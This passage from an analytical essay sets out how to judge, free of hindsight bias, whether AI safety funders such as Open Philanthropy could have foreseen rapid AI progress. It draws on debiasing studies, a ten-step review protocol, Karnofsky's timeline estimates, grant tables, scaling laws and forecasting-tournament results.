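Neither Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors nor Fischhoff's volunteers had to write down any alternatives. Methods that demand more of people have had better results. In Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), people judged how predictable various scientific findings had been. Their hindsight bias shrank when they had to consider how the studies could have turned out otherwise. Chen and colleagues later replicated the bias in the paper's first experiment, but that doesn't confirm the remedy.

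Arkes and colleagues tried something similar with 194 clinicians in 1988. The clinicians read a patient's symptoms and the possible diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal or Alzheimer's disease, and learned which was correct. Some also had to give a reason each diagnosis might have been correct. According to Roese and Vohs, giving reasons reduced the bias without eliminating it.

The best evidence against debiasing is *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004), which combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39. Studies that tested a way to reduce the bias didn't have smaller effects than the rest. This comparison groups all methods together, so weak ones could mask a good one, but it is a reason to expect only modest gains.

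General training doesn't seem to help much more. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) found a small average benefit across many biases (an effect size of 0.26), and it remains unclear whether the benefit lasts outside the classroom.

Roese and Vohs recommend considering two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of ten may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, argue from three experiments that explaining any plausible alternative, not just the exact opposite of what happened, leads people to consider others. A reviewer looking back at mid-2020 could explain how language models might have stopped improving, and how they might have kept improving but stayed too expensive for most people to use.

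In a *consider-the-opposite check*, reviewers apply the same idea to the verdict by asking whether they would still reach it if events had gone the other way. Fischhoff suggested an early version in 1976, advising people who receive a piece of information to ask themselves whether they would have believed the opposite. He admitted he had no evidence that this worked.

For the pre-2022 portfolio, the reviewer imagines that AI progress stalled in 2022 and judges the same grants again. The two probability estimates needn't be identical. In the earlier example, they were 34% after the surge and 22% after a stall. But if the reviewer went from "obviously coming" to "obviously hype", that would mean the judgment depended almost entirely on the outcome.

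### When the people responsible say nobody could have known

The evidence that people excuse their own failures in this way is mixed. Roese and Vohs cite eight studies in which people showed less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones. In a 1999 experiment by Therese Louie, people decided whether to buy a company's shares and then learned how the shares had performed. They showed hindsight bias when their decision turned out well but not when it turned out badly.

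Other studies suggest the opposite. This may be because insiders and bystanders differ in how much control they have. Another possible reason, according to Roese and Vohs, is that a setback makes people look for causes, which makes the result seem more inevitable, while their self-esteem makes them deny that they could have foreseen it. A funder could then sincerely say both that the surge was inevitable and that nobody could have foreseen it. Interviewers should ask about inevitability and foreseeability separately.

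Entrepreneurs don't fit the control explanation very well. Scribbr's *What Is Hindsight Bias?* describes a survey of 705 founders of failed startups. Before the failure, 77.3% expected success, but afterwards only 58% said they had. These founders had plenty of control, yet they remembered being more doubtful than they were. So a reviewer can't correct a funder's memories by assuming they always err in the same direction.

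People who worked for the funder shouldn't score its decisions, and neither should its prominent critics. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that instructing a jury to avoid hindsight bias doesn't help and that people have to write down their predictions in advance. Everyone in this dispute, including Yudkowsky, should follow that advice.

Scorers can't forget ChatGPT, but most of them won't know how a particular fellowship or research grant from 2018 turned out, so somebody else can remove those results from the file. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a similar proposal to split trials, so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before hearing about the harm.

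### A one-page protocol

1. **Fix the terms.** Write down the unit, the decision date and the standard. The defaults are the portfolio, separate reviews for 2016, mid-2020 and late 2021, and what a competent funder would have found out.
2. **Prepare the file.** A clerk who will not score anything collects documents from on or before the decision date, lists what other funders were supporting, and removes later results.
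3. **Choose the scorers.** Pick several people with no stake in the verdict. The funder's staff and critics may submit documents and correct errors.
4. **Write the alternatives.** Each scorer, working alone, describes two or three other ways AI could have developed after the decision date, and supports each with a reason from the file.
5. **Estimate the odds.** Each scorer writes down the probability of rapid progress that a competent funder would have given, and the range of readings they find plausible. Nobody discusses yet what probability would make the spending wrong.
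6. **Judge the process.** Scorers rate what the funder read, whom it consulted, whether it looked for disagreement and whether it recorded a forecast.
7. **Judge the spending.** Scorers compare the portfolio with the funder's own stated beliefs, and then with the estimates from step 5.
8. **Consider the opposite.** Each scorer reads a one-paragraph history in which AI stalled in 2022, and repeats steps 5 to 7. They must justify any changed verdict from the file or from a calculated revision of the odds. Otherwise they withdraw it.
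9. **Open the results.** The clerk restores the missing outcomes. Scorers may revise their estimates, but the originals stay beside them.
10. **Publish the disagreements.** Report each scorer's estimates and reasons as well as the average, since an average of 25% could come from a panel that agrees or from one split between 5% and 45%.

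## Recovering what funders believed and paid for

For each decision date, the clerk who prepares the file needs evidence of what the funder believed and a list of what it paid for. Open Philanthropy is the natural starting point because it was the field's largest funder and published a good deal of its reasoning at the time.

Open Philanthropy denied having any "institutional view" in a 2024 guide to its staff's writing on AI, since its staff and grantees often disagree. But Karnofsky explained in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that the organisation had deliberately given a few people, himself included, major weight in choosing causes and grants. His dated statements are therefore the best single guide to the thinking behind the early grants.

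### What Karnofsky wrote in 2016

In the key statement, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (6 May 2016), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He held this view with "moderate robustness", meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%.

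Karnofsky put little weight on expert surveys or projections of computing power. He relied mainly on long conversations with three friends who were researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Together with three other early-career researchers, they had been listing the basic abilities AI still lacked. The list didn't look especially long, many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. The combined views of the people compiling it pointed to a chance of at least 10% within 20 years.

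Recent results were consistent with that view. On a standard image-recognition test, the best program's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, while a trained human scored 5.1%. Karnofsky thought one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning, the method behind those results, might be enough.

Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't expect to convince readers, because his view depended on many undocumented conversations and his closest advisers were not a representative sample of the field. The post is strong evidence of what he believed but much weaker evidence that he was right. He did look for disagreement. In his case for entering the field, he reported that Open Philanthropy had asked for 35 conversations with researchers it didn't already know well and had held 25, although a few prominent people it suspected of being very sceptical declined.

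Karnofsky also wrote that a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems would have lowered his estimate, as would surveys in which experts gave a much later date by which they saw a 10% chance. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% chance or less of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

Both of his figures for AI are minimums, and he gave no median. He also thought transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". A critic who says that Open Philanthropy expected it around 2050 therefore needs to cite a later document.

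A reviewer also cannot use the May 2016 figure to explain earlier grants. Karnofsky recalled later in 2016 that he had significantly changed his mind about timelines during 2015. Open Philanthropy decided to contribute to the Future of Life Institute's research programme that year, while his view was still changing.

### The 2021 figures

Karnofsky published a fuller forecast in 2021. *AI Timelines* gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. That November he also wrote down how far someone else's estimate could differ from his before he would struggle to understand it, and he quoted those ranges in his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky. The table compares both sets of figures with other forecasts he cited in 2021.

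| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own | More than 10% | About 50% | About 67% |
| Range he could understand in others | 10–50% | 25–75% | 33–90% |
| Cotra's report, as he read it | More than 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
| Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Survey of AI researchers, as he read it | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |

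Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, had estimated the chance of such AI given only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. His report put the chance by about 2060 at 13%, while another from the same funder put it at 50% or more. Anyone who writes "Open Philanthropy believed" should therefore name the person and document they mean.

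Citing a forecast also doesn't mean adopting it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful.

Karnofsky's minimum probability for 2036 stayed at 10% from 2016 to 2021, but the time left shrank from 20 years to 15. Spread evenly, a 10% chance is about 0.53% a year over 20 years and about 0.70% a year over 15, so he had in effect raised the minimum yearly chance by about a third. His actual estimate could have moved by more or less than that.

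The definition changed too. In 2016 Karnofsky gave a detailed test. AI could pass it by, for instance, doing the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment, at roughly what it cost to employ people. In 2021 he used a looser definition, AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". The clerk should copy the definition into the file along with the number.

### What researchers expected

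Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed the available AI forecasts in 2016. Most surveys had asked enthusiasts, people outside the field or attendees of a particular conference. He thought only one avoided these problems, a survey by Müller and Bostrom of the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070, and the averages were 2034, 2072 and 2168.

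Drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives a chance of roughly 28% by 2036 using the medians, or 12% using the averages. Karnofsky's "at least 10%" was therefore well within leading researchers' forecasts, and if anything cautious, since he thought their milestone was harder to reach than his. But he had reservations about the surveys because he believed most respondents had answered without much thought.

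Muehlhauser's own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called it unstable. He suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate seems unreasonable and a longer one overconfident. The median published forecast had moved about a year later for every year that passed.

He also noticed that when he changed someone's mind about one of their reasons, their overall estimate rarely moved, and he wondered whether the same was true of his own forecasts. A reviewer should keep in mind that someone's published reasons may be sincere and still have had little to do with how they arrived at their estimate.

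By 2021, Karnofsky was citing a later survey with a median around 2060. He noted that researchers asked a slightly different question gave much later dates. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an independent check of his sources, reads the same survey as implying a 25% chance by 2036 instead of his 20%. The five-point gap won't change a verdict, but it is a reason to keep the original survey on file with the funder's summary.

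### The theory of patient giving

A funder needs more than a forecast to decide what to fund. Karnofsky's 2016 case for entering the field included the theory that philanthropy is good at giving steady, long-term support while fields and institutions grow. Funders who follow this theory choose groups largely for their leadership and mission, without demanding immediate plans for impact. Open Philanthropy already favoured this approach in immigration and macroeconomic policy.

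On this theory, a 20-year timeline is urgent. Suppose a donor pays for a new university centre in 2016. The centre takes on doctoral students in 2017, they graduate in 2022, and the best of them run their own research groups by 2028. If transformative AI arrives in 2036, those groups will have had only eight years to work.

Karnofsky's forecast had raised the cause's priority, and it also affected his view of technical research. He had previously given weight to the argument that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early safety work would be irrelevant. He now thought this argument was much weaker if transformative AI came within 20 years. Conversations about specific technical problems had also persuaded him that a good deal of work was worth doing regardless of when transformative AI arrived.

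Karnofsky preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios, above all field-building, to betting on a particular date. He planned to fund existing safety groups, academic centres, independent policy analysis and fellowships. He warned that large-scale giving might be a long way off, because few grants were ready to make and Open Philanthropy was more limited by senior staff time than by money.

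Policy work had the added difficulty that Open Philanthropy often couldn't tell whether a policy goal, such as tighter regulation, would help or hurt. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise no effect. That grant is worth 40 units on average, but only 20 if it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. So low policy spending in a given year doesn't show that the funder thought there was plenty of time.

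### Where the money went

The next table lists Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to May 2020 whose amounts appear in the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*. It is a worked example and leaves out many grants, including those to the first class of AI fellows in 2018 and the early ones to the Berkeley centre and the Future of Humanity Institute. A full review would start from Open Philanthropy's own database and continue to the end of 2021.

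| Year | Recipient | $ million | First sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | 30.00 | Short-horizon |
| 2017 | MIRI | 3.75 | Long-horizon |
| 2018 | Ought | 0.53 | Short-horizon |
| 2018 | University of Oxford, global politics of AI | 0.43 | Useful in both |
| 2018 | AI Impacts | 0.10 | Useful in both |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 55.00 | Useful in both |
| 2019 | AI fellowship, 8 researchers | 2.33 | Useful in both |
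| 2019 | MIRI | 2.11 | Long-horizon |
| 2019 | Ought | 1.00 | Short-horizon |
| 2019 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for the Berkeley centre | 0.96 | Useful in both |
| 2020 | MIRI | 6.24 | Long-horizon |
| 2020 | AI fellowship, 10 researchers | 2.30 | Useful in both |
| 2020 | Ought | 1.59 | Short-horizon |

These grants total $106.3 million: $33.8 million in 2017, $1.1 million in 2018, $61.4 million in 2019 and $10.1 million in the first five months of 2020. The 2020 grant to MIRI appears in most accounts as $7.7 million, but $1.46 million of that came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, so that portion doesn't belong in Open Philanthropy's portfolio.

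The yearly totals are weak evidence of how funders' beliefs changed. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, received its $55 million for five years of work, and spreading that grant evenly would cut the 2019 total to $17.4 million. Counting the whole grant in the year it was awarded is right for judging the funding decision, but spreading it out gives a better estimate of how much work the field could do in a given year. Open Philanthropy wrote that its yearly spending on AI governance (the policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI) depended heavily on staff time and on which opportunities arose. It listed 17 grants at least partly for governance in 2020 and only two in 2019, but one of those two was the CSET grant.

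From 2019, a committee set the size of some of the largest grants, including those to MIRI. Those amounts therefore reflect the committee's judgment as well as the beliefs of Open Philanthropy's leaders.

The other funders in the file were mostly much smaller. By the chronology's rough descriptions, about $0.8 million of the $1.8 million that the Long-Term Future Fund gave in 2019 went to AI safety. Jaan Tallinn's giving, much of it for AI safety, rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021. He had promised in 2020 to give each year at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, and the price then rose sharply. A reviewer who saw only the totals might think Tallinn had suddenly begun to expect AI sooner.

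### How far the sorting can move

To sort a grant by horizon, the reviewer uses documents from the time to work out how the funder could have expected it to help. The first sorting treats OpenAI as short-horizon because Open Philanthropy justified that grant partly by the chance that advanced AI might arrive early. Ought, which ran experiments on using machine learning to help people reason, goes in the same group. MIRI's mathematical theory counts as long-horizon. The policy institutes, the forecasting group AI Impacts, the fellowships and the engineers for the Berkeley centre could have helped whether advanced AI arrived early or late.

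Several of these labels are doubtful. The partnership with OpenAI might have been valuable even if AI had taken 40 years to arrive. CSET could advise governments immediately, which suggests a short horizon, but as a new institution it would need years to build a reputation. The fellowships supported researchers for about five years at the start of their careers, so much of the benefit could come later.

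Outsiders can't easily tell what the 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI paid for, because MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its research private by default. People who wrote annual reviews of the field's research complained about this at the time.

The next table shows how the shares shift when the reviewer changes one label at a time or leaves out the two largest grants. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

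| Change to the first sorting | Short-horizon | Long-horizon | Useful in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 11% | 57% |
| OpenAI becomes useful in both | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| CSET becomes short-horizon | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| CSET becomes long-horizon | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Fellowships become long-horizon | 31% | 16% | 53% |
| MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants become useful in both | 31% | 4% | 65% |
| Leave out OpenAI and CSET | 15% | 57% | 29% |

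OpenAI and CSET received 80% of the money, so the long-horizon share depends mostly on how their grants are labelled. A critic could leave out these two grants and say that most of the remaining money went to long-horizon work, while a defender could include them and put the long-horizon share at 11%, and both calculations would be correct. The reviewer should publish the whole range and spend most of the available time on the documents for these two grants, since relabelling any one of the smaller grants would barely change the result.

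Open Philanthropy handled a similar problem sensibly in its list of governance grants. For each of 37 grants, it guessed whether governance accounted for less than 35% of the work, 35% to 90%, or more than 90%. It put OpenAI in the middle group, which implies that between $10.5 million and $27 million of the grant supported governance. Reviewers could do the same for time horizons by recording a range for each doubtful grant and adding up the low and high ends separately.

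### Missing and late records

The surviving documents probably make people's timelines look longer than they were. One person who replied to Yudkowsky in 2025 recalled a private 2018 talk by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important enough to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

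People who expected AI to take 50 years had no comparable reason to keep quiet. But the story comes from one person, who told it seven years later without naming anyone, and it concerns advisers rather than the staff who approved grants. It is enough to justify asking Open Philanthropy for its notes from 2018, but not assuming that its leaders secretly held short timelines.

For future cases, another commenter suggested publishing a *hash* of any belief that has to stay private. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code, but if the author later releases the text, anyone can check that it produces the same code. This proves that the author had written the text by the date they published the hash.

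Some records are dated later than the thinking they contain. In 2023, Davidson published a model of how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of mental work to automating all of it. The model implied shorter timelines than Cotra's report and came out about two months after ChatGPT. Someone who did much of the engineering wrote that the basic model and argument were in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and testing the results. That work would explain the delay without supposing that Open Philanthropy held the model back until short timelines were respectable.

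If the spreadsheet's revision history confirms this, reviewers can treat the argument as available to Open Philanthropy when it made grants at the very end of 2021. They shouldn't treat the published numbers the same way, because those may have changed during the extra year. Neither version is relevant to grants made in 2017.

Online documents also change after publication. Muehlhauser updated his review of forecasts in April, May and July 2016, and Karnofsky's case for entering the field has a note from June 2016. The clerk should find an archived copy from before the decision date and trace quotations to where they first appeared. In the 2025 discussion, one participant dismissed a statement by Karnofsky about the risk of an AI takeover because it came from December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, but Karnofsky was quoting himself from that August.

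Recollections are hardest to use when they summarise several years. In December 2025 Karnofsky wrote that his November 2021 figures described his thinking then and "broadly for several years before that too". The 2021 post supports the claim about 2021. For the earlier years, the 2016 statement supports only the 10% minimum and doesn't give a median for 2018 or 2019.

He also wrote that a "10-50% chance" by 2036 had felt like plenty to motivate urgent action. But in 2021, 10% was his own minimum and 50% was the highest figure he could understand someone else holding. A reader who saw only the later version might reasonably guess that he had estimated about 30%.

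Critics' memories need the same checks. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the organisation's view and would influence whether MIRI got funding. One commenter who had worked at the Berkeley centre agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary for 2020, although it left out a lot of detail. Another commenter thought many staff had expected AI sooner. A staff survey or grant memo from the time would help settle this, but more recollections gathered in 2026 probably wouldn't.

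Of the recollections, Karnofsky's account of his own planning matters most for the defence. He wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. If he did, the funder prepared for the early arrival of advanced AI much more deliberately than its public grant pages suggest. Such planning usually leaves agendas, memos or emails, and a reviewer should ask for them before giving him credit for it.

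## Establishing what could have been foreseen by the end of 2021

People who disagree about whether the surge in AI progress was foreseeable are often answering different questions. A reviewer needs to ask separately whether fast progress looked possible, how probable it was, when it would come and by what route. Someone who lives beside a river may know that it can flood without knowing the odds for this year, the month, or whether the water will come over the bank or up through the drains. Knowing the odds would help them decide how much insurance to buy, and knowing the route would help them decide where to put sandbags.

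The surge is also a different milestone from transformative AI, the subject of most of the forecasts from 2016 to 2021. Someone whose median forecast for transformative AI was 2050 could have expected very capable chatbots in the 2020s without contradicting themselves.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

The best public evidence arrived in 2020. Developers train a language model to predict the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts, and is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. In January of that year, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased computing power, the amount of text, or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

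The curve is a power law. When a model is the best size for the computing power C used to train it, its loss is proportional to C^−0.05, so ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range, and details such as the number of layers in the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of the range, though they pointed out that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

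GPT-3 tested the trend at a larger scale in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and its loss fell roughly as predicted. It could also do tasks nobody had specifically trained it for, such as unscrambling anagrams, after seeing a few examples. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that this supported the old and unpopular idea that simple networks will keep becoming more intelligent if developers give them enough data and computing power.

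A funder who read this material in 2020 had good reason to think fast progress was possible and that language models might be the route, but the material gave no date. Gwern calculated that GPT-3's loss was about 1.73 and that a thousand times more computing power would bring it down to about 1.24. As a geometric average, GPT-3 gave the correct next token a probability of about 18%, and the larger model would give it about 29%. Gwern asked what such a model would learn, and answered "I don't know." The formula predicts the loss but not whether a model at 29% could write software.

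*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tried to fill that gap by using the benchmark scores of the eight different-sized models in the GPT-3 paper to project the scores of larger models. It also warned that benchmark scores don't follow directly from the scaling laws, which describe only next-token prediction.

GPT-3 surprised even Gwern, one of the most enthusiastic public advocates of scaling, who had expected the gains to be fading by about 100 billion parameters and knew of nobody who had predicted its new abilities quantitatively. Gwern also doubted that the investment race would happen, writing that it was unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

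Other readers were less impressed. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled a consensus that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, because a model over 100 times larger had only moderately improved test scores. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, written while GPT-3 was still the standard of comparison, predicted that GPT-3's successors would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That prediction was wrong, but the essay set out the enthusiasts' argument before answering it. A funder who read both sides would have found a real disagreement rather than an obvious truth that people were ignoring.

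Gwern has edited the page since 2020. In October 2025, an editor answered one of its original questions, whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, with "Roughly, yes."

### What a few insiders believed earlier

Some people inside the labs seem to have reached similar conclusions before the scaling-law paper. *What just happened?*, a retrospective by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, reports that Dario Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document in about 2018 arguing for the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly the view that existing methods would scale up easily with more computing power. The researcher also remembers Jan Leike giving DeepMind's safety team a talk in 2019 that argued for timelines of about six years on similar grounds. By the researcher's account, almost nobody else at DeepMind was sympathetic except its co-founder Shane Legg.

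If these memories are right, at least one person saw it coming. But neither the document nor the talk was public, so under the competent-funder standard they count only against a funder who had access to them. Open Philanthropy might have had access, since Karnofsky had relied on Amodei's advice in 2016 and later sat on the board of OpenAI, where Amodei worked.

Even a funder who had read the document in 2018 would have had to side with Amodei against most researchers, before the scaling-law paper had tested his argument.

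### Kokotajlo's scenario

The most impressive public forecast came late in the period, in August 2021, when Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026. He reviewed it in an interview by Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. In the story, excitement about chatbots builds through 2023, when revenue is high enough to cover training costs of more than $100 million. By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them work for longer before answering, in groups that he called "bureaucracies". AI assistants arrive in 2026.

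He also made some clear mistakes. He expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political camps, and he expected the chip shortage to ease by 2024, but it got worse. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he predicted that American restrictions on chip exports to China would come in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used purpose-built exercises in mathematics, programming and web research.

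An outside reader graded 35 of the predictions, covering 2022 to 2024, in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025). The yearly rows add up to 19 fully correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong (the printed totals contain an error). The fully correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. These are one person's grades, and many of the predictions depend on the same assumption, that language models would keep improving, so the 19 correct predictions are much weaker evidence than 19 independent ones would be.

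Kokotajlo told Collier that he asked what the obvious next step would be once a technology existed, and that he was somewhat lucky with the years. He also based his projections of model growth partly on the work of Ajeya Cotra, whose report is Yudkowsky's main example of bad forecasting. So at least one person who took Cotra's work seriously predicted the 2020s much more accurately than the report's headline date would suggest.

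For most of the portfolio, though, the scenario came too late to matter.

### What paid forecasters expected in 2021

Forecasts from people who had a reason to be accurate help show how probable fast progress looked. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and another of Karnofsky's three advisers from 2016, commissioned some through the forecasting company Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes the two most notable benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

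| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, where the best score in 2021 was 6.9%, they had not expected any system to pass 50% until 2025. On the altered images, which test how well a system resists attack, progress was slower than they expected.

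The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was only about $20 per question. The website also limited how wide some of their ranges could be. Steinhardt therefore paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety faced no such limits and gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

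The MATH result is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks. Google's record-breaking model appeared on the day the question closed, and until then the record was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and people might now cite it as an example of hype. The forecasters badly underestimated how far one model could jump, but it was partly chance that their forecast turned out too low rather than too high.

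*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the experiment as finding that AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on short-range questions) both underestimated progress. The evidence about experts is limited for the first year. Steinhardt explains that he relied on informal hallway conversations and his own surprise at how bullish the 2021 forecasts were. Experts who gave formal predictions the following year did fairly well.

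Steinhardt has since written that Open Philanthropy paid for the Hypermind forecasts. Seeking outside estimates counts in the funder's favour on process. By August 2021, the funder therefore had a forecast that AI would go from solving 7% of hard mathematics problems to more than half within four years. The forecast underestimated the pace, but it was already a reason to expect faster progress than before.

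Earlier forecasts gave no indication that people were underestimating AI progress. A July 2021 study of 64 resolved questions about AI, cited in an analysis on Open Philanthropy's website, found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Someone who corrected for that apparent bias at the end of 2021 would have adjusted their forecasts in the wrong direction, toward slower progress.

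### The 2022 tournament

The largest test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, after the period ended. It collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

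| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Defenders of the funders can cite these figures. The tournament's forecasters had all the public evidence from 2021 and from several months after, and some of them cited Steinhardt's MATH result as a warning not to underestimate progress. If people with all that evidence gave such outcomes a 10% to 25% chance, it is hard to blame a funder for not giving them 60% a year earlier. The experts were hardly hostile to concerns about AI, either. A comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the finding that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many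 people in that movement worry about AI.

The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. Assuming that experts underestimate new technology would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

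But forecasters can miss evidence that is available. In the tournament's first stage, according to Steinhardt, superforecasters put the top of their range for MATH in 2024 at 55%, apparently because they had missed Google's result of 50%, published at about the time they were forecasting. The work was also demanding. Participants described losing motivation, and one needed about 90 minutes for a single first forecast. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A funder that cared about AI could reasonably be expected to have read the evidence more carefully than a tired volunteer with dozens of questions to answer.

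Individual forecasters also did worse than two very simple methods, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. But the comparison covers all 38 questions that had resolved, not only those on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have been a very poor way to predict MATH scores. The result is a reason to trust the forecasters less, but it doesn't show that a better method for predicting AI progress was available.

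The averages are also limited evidence because the four outcomes mostly depended on the same progress in language models. The experts' four probabilities add up to 0.99, so they expected about one of the outcomes to happen, and all four did. This is closer to one surprise than to four, and events with a probability of 25% happen quite often. The average also leaves out other indicators of AI progress that were among the tournament's resolved questions.

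### Why the date was the hardest part

To use a scaling law to predict when an ability will arrive, a forecaster has to know the loss at which it appears and how quickly companies will buy more computing power. In 2021 nobody could estimate the first well, and the tournament results suggest that most informed people were badly wrong about the second.

*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's estimates of yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs with those of the research group Epoch. Superforecasters expected 6% to 11% a year, and experts 6% to 20%. Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Over five years, 11% annual growth multiplies spending by 1.7, and 91% multiplies it by about 25. Someone who accepted everything in the scaling-law paper could still have expected slow progress if they assumed that investors would lose interest.

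That assumption was reasonable in 2020, when Gwern shared a version of it. GPT-3 had cost a few million dollars to train, and its announcement had attracted little attention. Whether anyone would spend a thousand times more depended on whether the product would sell, and there was very little evidence before ChatGPT that it would.

### Counting the forecasts that failed

Critics who cite Amodei, Leike and Kokotajlo as people who foresaw what happened are choosing those names with hindsight. If 20 people each publish a bold forecast, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking prescient by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95^20). To judge whether short-timeline forecasters knew something or were lucky, the reviewer has to list all of them, including those whose predicted dates have passed.

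| Forecast | Public at the time? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2000s: human-level AI in the late 2020s | Yes | Open |
| Two safety researchers, 2017: about five years | Unclear | Missed |
| Earliest median at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2017: 2024 | No | Date has passed |
| Yudkowsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, 2017: AI kills everyone by 1 January 2030 | Yes | Open |
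| Leike, 2019: about six years | No | Date has passed, exact milestone unrecorded |
| Amodei, date uncertain: human-level AI by about now | Unclear | Too early, according to Kokotajlo |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: yearly scenario to 2026 | Yes | Just over half fully correct for 2022 to 2024 |

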